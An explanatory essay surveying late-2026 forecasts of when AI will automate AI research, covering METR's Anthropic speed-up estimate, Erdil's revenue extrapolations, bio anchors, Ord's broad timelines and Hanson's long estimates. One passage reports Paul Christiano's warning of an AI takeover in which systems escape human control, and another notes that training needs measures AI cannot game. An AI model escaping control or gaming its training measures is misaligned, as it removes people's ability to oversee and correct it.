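Research taste, meaning judgment about what to try, matters because AI already does much of the coding. The project sees people's better taste as one of the main reasons companies still need human researchers. That method has two dates because the calculation can either include or ignore uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for uplift per point depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff surveys are right about that, the date is December, but if AI was hardly helping, its help has grown faster since then and the date is July.

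The first four rows don't model further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late if that feedback loop is strong. The full model includes the loop, which is one reason its date is the earliest. That date moves later when the group also requires its simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

Every author thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Until METR's report, Eli Lifland's median estimate for SAR was about 2030.

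The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them start from the same year of data at the same company. If Anthropic's recent pace is misleading, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction. The full model also relies on the few simulations that match an outcome it had given a very low probability. This works well if those simulations reproduce the outcome's real cause, but the outcome may also mean that the model contains a mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for one and reached no strong conclusions. February 2027 therefore deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations to the second half of the year.

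### Other forecasts from November

Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November, partly because of different evidence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, which is public, so his argument doesn't depend on what METR saw inside Anthropic. But progress could be slower in AI research than in mathematics, even if AI is equally good at having ideas in both, because AI researchers often need large amounts of computing power to find out whether an idea works, while mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment.

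Paul Christiano's warnings concern a different end point, a takeover in which AI systems escape human control. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he described a high risk of this within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Christiano also told Patel that a takeover could come within six to twelve months at the current pace, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Neither figure is a median date, because Christiano was describing an early danger worth preparing for. Still, a takeover so soon would presumably require something close to SAR even sooner.

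Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He is cautious partly because, when growth is rapid, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings because they had discounted what the companies were already telling them. Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, with about a 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert.

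OpenAI's target is also later than 2027. According to The Indian Express, the company reports strong progress toward building an AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could be less capable than SAR, so the target gives only limited support to the AI Futures Project's date.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the size of the speed-up is hard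 to determine.

METR takes no payment for such work, and it was free to say whether its findings depended on evidence Anthropic had removed. Both facts make its judgment more credible, but it could still be wrong. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

The public evidence is open to several interpretations. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, making its recent progress look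 faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the data well. The difference matters for extrapolating to 2027, because a steeper slope continues, while a jump adds to next year's progress only if something like it happens again.

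An unusually slow baseline would also inflate the ratio. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. This weakens the case that AI is speeding itself up more than it weakens the case for an early date, because the simple research-taste extrapolation starts from Anthropic's recent gain in points per year. If the measured rate is right, slow growth in earlier years doesn't change it.

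The cause of the acceleration matters more for what happens afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Such a method can raise the pace for a while without starting a feedback loop. METR's 80% applies only to the acceleration in October 2026, while the measured 1.9 is an average that includes late 2025, when other causes mattered more. The calculation of 1.7 combines the two figures, so it assumes that the current pace is close to the yearly average.

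### How much faster people really work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the tenfold increase that Cotra calculated but does little to confirm it. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

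Other measurements give much smaller numbers. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), participants reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Writing three times as many scripts does not necessarily produce three times as much useful research. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before the introduction of coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder.

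Experiments would be better than self-reports, but they have become harder to run. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI, and found speed-up factors of only 1.04 to 1.2. In a February update, METR (2026) warned that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most are probably missing from the results, so the true speed-up is likely higher. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who were running several AI agents at once. METR considers the experiment only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

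Doubts about self-reports weaken the 2027 forecast only somewhat. The method in the table that relies most directly on self-reports gives the latest date, mid-2028. If staff exaggerate, that date should probably be later, but the research-taste estimate doesn't use their answers. Such doubts weaken Cotra's figure for labour more, because the polls are the only direct evidence that researchers at Anthropic are working close to ten times as fast.

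### Clean tests and messy work

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real projects come with vague instructions, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts from benchmarks therefore greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies, and the gap has been widening.

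Naam made little use of data from Anthropic because the company has not released enough detail, so his evidence and METR's can both be correct. An AI that needs new instructions every few hours can still greatly speed up a researcher's work, and METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance. But for SAR, the company would have to dismiss its researchers and rely on AI for the messy parts of their work too. If AI improves slowly at long, messy tasks, assistance could continue to grow through 2027 without the company reaching SAR.

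The argument is limited because a forecast of SAR does not require AI to be good at every kind of messy work. AI research takes place largely on computers, and companies have more reason to automate it than almost anything else. Five months of data from one company is also a short record. But the argument still applies to the hardest part of the forecast, which is how long AI will take to go from helping researchers to replacing them. A year of measured progress on well-specified tasks cannot establish that.

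### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater computing power and organisational investment.

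This is evidence against assuming that any company with good coding models will see its progress double. It is weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, which requires only one company to build SAR. Google DeepMind may have been using AI less effectively than Anthropic, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview published on November 29. AI's contribution may have grown quickly after the October report. Both accounts could also be true of the same period if research was getting harder, because AI could then have supplied a large part of the gains while the overall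 pace stayed level. Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measured rate, so the October index remains the better evidence on the lab's pace, and a newer reading would help show which explanation is right.

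## Estimates of one to several decades

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI will take longer to arrive. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) lists his median date for full automation as 2040 and the chance he gives to an intelligence explosion before 2029 as about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put that chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

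Erdil's dates have moved earlier too. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put the full automation of remote work (jobs that people can do from home) at roughly 2045, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. His median has moved about five years earlier in nineteen months, or more if "full automation" in the 2026 debate also covered physical jobs.

### Which trend to extend

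Forecasters who expect advanced AI within a few years usually extend a trend in test scores. Erdil objects that no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, so nobody knows what score would show that AI can do it. People who feel that AI has come a long way and has little left to learn face the same difficulty. Labour's share of the US economy is more closely tied to automation than test scores are, but extending that trend would put full automation a century or more away.

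In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, discussed results on GDPval in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* GDPval is OpenAI's set of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of the tasks. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI systems.

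AI did much worse at running a whole business. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, AI models finished with about $10,000, while the test's designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000.

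These results support Erdil's claim that benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful work, but they don't show that AI is decades away from doing that work. A year earlier the models had made only $1,000 from the vending machine, and developers have released stronger models since July. New cafés run by people often fail too. Wiblin thinks nobody can yet tell whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, because no common scale covers both.

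People who expect advanced AI sooner also reply that AI doesn't need to be good at most jobs to improve quickly. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. If AI gets good at improving models on those measures, it can produce a more general successor, which can then learn the messy jobs.

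One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in finding training data and measures that AI can't game. Patel answered the point about data with a study he had done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that between 2019 and 2026, better data had contributed more to pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better model designs had. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields. This makes it more plausible that AI could take over the work on data, at least for pre-training. The study is weaker evidence about jobs like managing a café, where the results of a decision may take months to appear.

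### From Nvidia's sales to a date

Erdil considers revenue a better guide than benchmarks. He uses the sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers. To estimate a date from those sales, he needs a level of revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work.

Erdil started from American wages. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

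As of April 2025, exponential growth would have brought Nvidia's sales to that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 sales had grown closer to linearly, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching the level would take centuries. Erdil thought the linear projection was much too pessimistic and unbroken exponential growth was unrealistic. He preferred a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time sales double, compared with 50% under linear growth.

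Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), up from $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). Multiplying by four gives annual rates of about $463 billion and $228 billion. The calculation below is not Erdil's own, but it uses his threshold of $20 trillion.

| How sales grow from October 2026 | Time to reach $20 trillion | Date |
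|---|---|---|
| They double every year | 5.4 years | 2032 |
| The growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | About 20 years | About 2047 |
| They rise by $235 billion every year | 83 years | About 2110 |

Sales have to grow 43-fold, or about 5.4 doublings. On the middle curve, the last doubling took one year, so the next takes 1.4 years, the one after that two, and the sixth would take more than eight. The total is 20 years, or 14 if the slowdown starts one doubling later.

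The estimate therefore depends mainly on the assumed growth curve. Raising the threshold to $30 trillion would add only seven months if growth is exponential, but more than 40 years if it is linear.

Recent sales fit the exponential better than either alternative, and the slowdown Erdil expected has not appeared so far. Sales grew by 62% in the year to October 2025, when each quarter added about $22 billion to the annual rate, close to his straight line. They grew by 103% in the following year, when each quarter added about $59 billion. Extrapolating his exponential curve gave 2032 or 2033 when he wrote, and it still gives 2032.

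Erdil can reply that fast growth often stops suddenly. By his figures, the yearly revenue of internet companies rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average, and is still below $10 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would also have to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil's figures imply is nearly a fifth of the world's current output. Investors could hardly pay for that many chips in the hope of future returns, so the last few doublings would probably require AI to be replacing a great deal of paid work already.

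Chip sales also measure what companies spend on AI, which may be more than they earn from it. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and that its data centres will need to bring in about that much revenue a year to earn a good return. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year.

But using the AI companies' own revenue would make the date earlier. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. At that rate, revenue of $200 billion at the end of 2026 would reach Erdil's threshold in early 2029. Few people expect such growth to last, but the example shows that the choice of revenue series can move the date by years, even with the same assumed curve.

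### Missing abilities and computing power

Erdil bases a separate argument on what AI still cannot do. He draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard to automate, while tasks they find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy to automate. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists the abilities he considered most lacking: acting independently towards a goal, common sense and routine physical work. His median estimate at the time for when US growth would exceed 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected it between 2035 and 2040.

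The paradox also affects how much computing power AI needs. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. If this advantage keeps shrinking as AI takes on more human work, the last jobs to be automated will need a great deal of computing power.

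Wiblin reports that Redwood Research found AI systems complete METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. In January he had thought that AI was on course to become uneconomical, but this analysis changed his mind. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, though, so the result may not apply to the jobs that Erdil expects to be hardest.

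AI has also become useful without some of the abilities that sceptics considered essential. Wiblin points out that coding agents improved greatly at the end of 2025 although he could see no progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. AI needs far more data than a person does, but Kokotajlo told Patel that this need would "melt away" once AI had automated AI research. That will not persuade someone who doubts, as Erdil does, that automated research would speed up progress so much.

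Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, and assumes that a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about $4\times10^{21}$ operations a second, equivalent to four million brains. He calculated that by the end of his 20 years, with chips getting cheaper at the usual rate and companies spending $10 trillion a year on them, the total would reach $10^{26}$, about ten times the capacity of all human brains.

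Growing from $4\times10^{21}$ to $10^{26}$ in 20 years requires an increase of about 66% a year. Wiblin says the world's available AI computing power is tripling every year. If it kept tripling from the end of 2024, it would match eight billion brains around the end of 2031, so the argument supports a wait of decades only if growth slows a lot.

Limits on chip production are a good reason to expect some slowdown. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. AI's share of the supply can grow faster for a while, because manufacturers can divert production from phones, games consoles and other computers. But if AI used an eighth of all advanced chips and its share doubled every year, it would use all of them after three years. From then on, its supply could grow only as fast as total production, though better chip designs would still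 help. Wiblin thinks AI will be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, and that progress will probably slow afterward unless developers find something new.

If AI automates its own research in 2027 or 2028, as some people expect, this limit will come too late to matter much. But a shortage may already have begun. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin attributes the rise to AI becoming useful faster than companies can add chips. The rise is evidence against Erdil's expectation that revenue per chip would stay flat or even fall by 2030, but it also shows how much developers already depend on a limited supply.

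### Biological anchors

In a 2020 forecast known as biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Cotra estimated the amount needed for human-level AI by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Most of them started from the brain's computation, but one used the roughly $10^{45}$ operations that all animal brains had performed during evolution.

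She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which counts both the computation developers can buy and how efficiently their algorithms use it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports the resulting median as 2050.

Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her main error was in forecasting the efficiency of algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had relied mostly on a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, and she said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

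Errors in a growth rate compound over such a long distance. Growing by a factor of a trillion takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model included AI's help with AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. When John Crox put newer growth figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved to 2030. Cotra had already changed her median to 2040 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now generally centre on the 2030s.

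Critics had attacked the biological comparisons most, but those turned out to matter little because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out. The updated date of 2030 depends on effective compute continuing to grow at about its recent pace, and a chip shortage would slow that growth.

### Broad timelines

Cotra's model gave advanced AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that people should respond to such uncertainty by spreading their probability over a much wider range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

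Ord bases his case partly on the disagreement among well-informed people. Someone confident of a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone outside it is wrong, including people with different evidence and experience. Ord also points out that individual experts' ranges are wide. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

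Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if its goals are bad, and will have doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about one in five. On a forecast like this, AI may transform the world within a few years, but will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord suspects that many arguments about timelines are between people who each stress one of these two points.

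He gives reasons for the long tail in an interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). AI has repeatedly passed a test that seemed to be the last one, and people have then noticed another ability it lacked. Nobody knows how many such steps are left. If more computing power has not produced extremely capable AI by the mid-2030s, the field may need a new idea, which could take a long time to find.

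Even a superintelligent system might lack experience. Ord compares it to a brilliant graduate who would still start in an entry-level job, because running a large company takes knowledge of its culture and of events that happen perhaps once a decade. He thinks this lack of experience could add a delay of six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies of an AI could shorten the delay by pooling what they learn, but they could not learn from events that have not happened yet.

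A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ord's *Broad Timelines* found that taking other people's views seriously widened the range of dates and moved the median later, but also raised the chance of a very early date. Ord accepts this, and says he can't rule out advanced AI arriving in nine months.

New evidence should also narrow the range somewhat. Ord gave his figures before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree, which is a reason to keep the range wide, but its middle may belong a little earlier than 2038.

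Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to plan for whichever date is most convenient. Long projects can still be worthwhile. The chance that AI comes before a five-year project pays off might cut the project's expected value by a fifth or even by half, but it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

### Wiblin's four reasons for a longer wait

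Wiblin expects AI somewhat sooner than Ord does. In July he thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. By his account, the evidence from 2026 had brought his timeline forward by about a year. But he saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s, for which he gave four reasons.

Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It may need the judgment of the best researchers, or it may manage with mediocre judgment if enough copies work fast enough. METR's assessment is some evidence that mediocre judgment could be enough, since AI had greatly sped up research at Anthropic while still mainly assisting people. This evidence is limited because those people were still supplying much of the judgment.

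Current models may also lack abilities that existing training methods cannot easily produce, such as learning from a few examples or having original insights. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. By November, Patel was describing GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. This greatly weakens the doubt that AI can solve problems that have defeated the best mathematicians. It is a weaker answer to Ord, who considers inventing a new branch of mathematics harder and more important than proving a theorem. Patel also said the same model could not do his video editing.

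The third uncertainty is how far skill at coding and mathematics carries over to other work. Models improve at both by making repeated attempts that a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever worked. Ord observes that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Patel replies that AI methods tend to spread beyond their original use. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. His examples are good evidence that a method can work in many fields, but each field may need its own source of feedback.

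Finally, automating AI research might not speed it up very much, because experiments would still need computing power. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, progress might only double in speed, or it might become 10 or 20 times as fast. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that some research has to happen in sequence, so millions of virtual researchers could not do it all at once.

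METR found that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled, well before full automation, which makes the low end of Wiblin's range look too low. The finding is much less of a problem for Erdil, because the explosion he doubts would be far larger, with something like ten years of progress in six months, about 20 times the normal pace. He told Patel there was a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years.

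## Estimates of a century or more

Robin Hanson's median date for human-level AI is about 2150, more than a century later than Erdil's. He relies mainly on experienced researchers' estimates of how much of the work is done. Laplace's rule, an even simpler method, also gives a long estimate, using only the number of years in which people have tried and failed to build human-level AI. Both methods depend on assumptions that the last six years have tested.

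### How far AI has come in twenty years

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, his old specialty, and considered how much the field had changed. He guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that in twenty years it had come 5–10% of the way from where it started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

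If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes $20/f$ years, which is 200 years at 10% and 400 at 5%, including the twenty already gone. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers, and the last column below gives extrapolations from some of them.

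| Expert and year | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
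| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that researchers couldn't redraw its boundaries around whatever had gone well. This was sensible, but he had no systematic way of choosing whom to ask. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample chosen without objective criteria.

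The division also magnifies small differences. Few people could say with confidence whether their field had come 5% or 10% of the way in the past twenty years, yet the lower answer adds two centuries to the estimate.

### Why a larger survey gave 36 years

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey. Respondents named their subfield, how long they had worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (AI Impacts, 2020) extrapolated from these answers and Hanson's to estimate the number of years remaining from 2020. The median was 372 years for Hanson's group of about 15 experts and 36 years for the 107 usable answers from the larger survey.

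The figure of 372 looks more precise than it is. An answer of 5% in 2012 produces exactly that number, because 5% in 20 years implies 400 years in total, and 28 of those had passed by 2020.

Part of the difference comes from experience. Hanson asked only people who had spent at least twenty years in their field, and in the larger survey, answers from people with that much experience also implied a much longer wait.

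| Time in the subfield | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

This pattern would appear if progress had sped up, even if everyone judged past progress correctly. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. Someone who was there for all twenty years has seen 15% covered, and at that rate the remaining 85% would take another 113 years. Someone who arrived for the last five has seen 10% covered, which implies another 43 years.

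Two thirds of the respondents to the 2016 survey said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts also considers it possible that newcomers overestimate the importance of recent advances. The newcomers' shorter estimate is better than the veterans' if the recent pace continued, but not if it was temporary.

Experience can't explain the whole gap, since 142 years is still much less than 372. The 142-year estimate rests on only eight answers, so it could easily be off by decades. The surveys also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey, because AI Impacts asked only machine-learning researchers. The larger survey therefore left out some of the slowest parts if human-level AI needs separate progress in those fields, but the slow progress of older approaches matters much less if machine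 learning can supply the same abilities.

Both extrapolations assume that human-level AI arrives when the *median* subfield reaches human level. If AI had to match people at nearly everything, it would arrive only once the slowest subfields reached that level, and Dollar's answer implies that robotic grasping alone would take about two thousand years.

### What a constant pace assumes

Assuming a constant pace of progress also means assuming that researchers' resources keep growing as fast as they did during the years Hanson asked about. If the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold every twenty years, 372 years of the same growth would multiply it by about $10^{56}$. Starting from the $10^{23}$ operations used to train GPT-3, that comes to $10^{79}$, vastly more than even Cotra's evolution-based estimate.

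Hanson could reply that computing power will stop growing long before then, which will slow progress. But human-level AI seems very unlikely to need more than a trillion trillion times the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. More likely, people's sense of "5% of the way" doesn't rise linearly with research resources.

Such a percentage can be misleading. For example, a sum of money that doubles every year for twenty years reaches only 0.1% of its final size after ten years. Someone who extrapolated linearly from that percentage would expect the whole process to take about ten thousand years, even though it is already half over.

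This objection weakens Hanson's estimate more than it weakens his general doubt. If AI lacks ideas rather than computing power, nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance to advanced AI.

### Small steps and specialised tools

Hanson also has reasons to think that AI will not suddenly leap ahead of the surveys. One is that progress isn't very "lumpy", meaning that little of it comes in a few large jumps. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he pointed out that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that this pattern is the same in every academic field, including mathematics. He sees a similar pattern in engineering. The best locomotives have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Even a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well.

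He accepted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a large single advance, but he thought it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

Citations are an imperfect measure of this because they count how often researchers refer to a paper, not how much its idea improves a working system. The paper that introduced the transformer could receive a tiny share of all computer science citations even though almost every leading language model uses the design.

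Hanson thinks intelligence consists largely of many small, specialised tools, since most of what people learn at school or at work is useful for particular tasks. He applies this view even to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He reads the research as suggesting that fairly modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking allowed humans to accumulate culture, which explains the rest of the difference.

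That example also supports the opposite conclusion. If modest changes to a brain could lead from chimpanzee life to human civilisation, modest changes to an AI system's design might greatly increase its abilities once it passes some threshold.

### Demonstrations and distant questions

In 1983 Hanson, then a 25-year-old physics student, read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI, thought machines must soon surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He now calls that judgment "quite wrong". By his count, such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and each time many people concluded that human-level AI was near. In the 1960s, for example, they thought a machine that could play chess well could surely do anything.

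An impressive demonstration is weak evidence on its own that advanced AI is near, because people saw equally impressive ones when it was still far off. Hanson wants evidence that the current boom is different.

Hanson also distrusts direct questions about dates because of construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people think about distant and abstract matters in simple terms and neglect the details. He told AI Impacts that someone may be sure of having a happy marriage one day, but much less sure how the next week with a particular partner will go. "When will AI reach human level?" is an abstract question. Hanson puts more trust in the answer of a specialist who has spent twenty years on one problem, because that person knows which obstacles remain. He added the condition that researchers must still be facing similar problems with similar tools.

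### Hanson's date of 2150

Hanson's date of 2150 also depends on how income is divided between people and technology. Far more is paid for human labor than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. Hanson wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. He considered his date very uncertain but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He probably wrote this around 2022, since GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news at the time.

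Hanson had hardly changed his view by July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira's account, *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, reports that he thought AGI could take a hundred years. The measure Hanson cared about most was the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people. He said it was "not at all crazy" to expect that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. This claim is weaker than his median of 2150, because people could still be better at a few jobs in a world that AI had otherwise transformed.

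His more recent post on Overcoming Bias, *AI is Acceleration*, apparently from February 2026, gives no new date. In it he writes that recent events have taught people little more about the social impact of future AI.

### What a mean of two centuries implies

If the mean wait for human-level AI is 200 years, the chance that it arrives in the next ten varies greatly with how lumpy progress is. If its arrival depends only on one discovery that could come at any time, the yearly chance is 0.5%, and the chance within ten years is $1-0.995^{10}$, or about 5%. Hanson said that on such a view, even a 0.5% chance of arrival next year might justify preparing for it.

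He thinks this overstates the chance of an early arrival, because human-level AI probably needs many advances. The table below divides the work into equal, sequential steps. Each step has a constant yearly chance of being completed, and the mean time to complete them all is always 200 years.

| Steps needed | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 139 years |
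| 2 | 0.5% | 9% | 168 years |
| 5 | Less than 0.001% | 0.9% | 187 years |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.03% | 193 years |

If advanced AI takes ten steps to develop, an early arrival would require luck at every step. This is why Hanson, who expects gradual progress, is so confident that AI won't surprise everyone.

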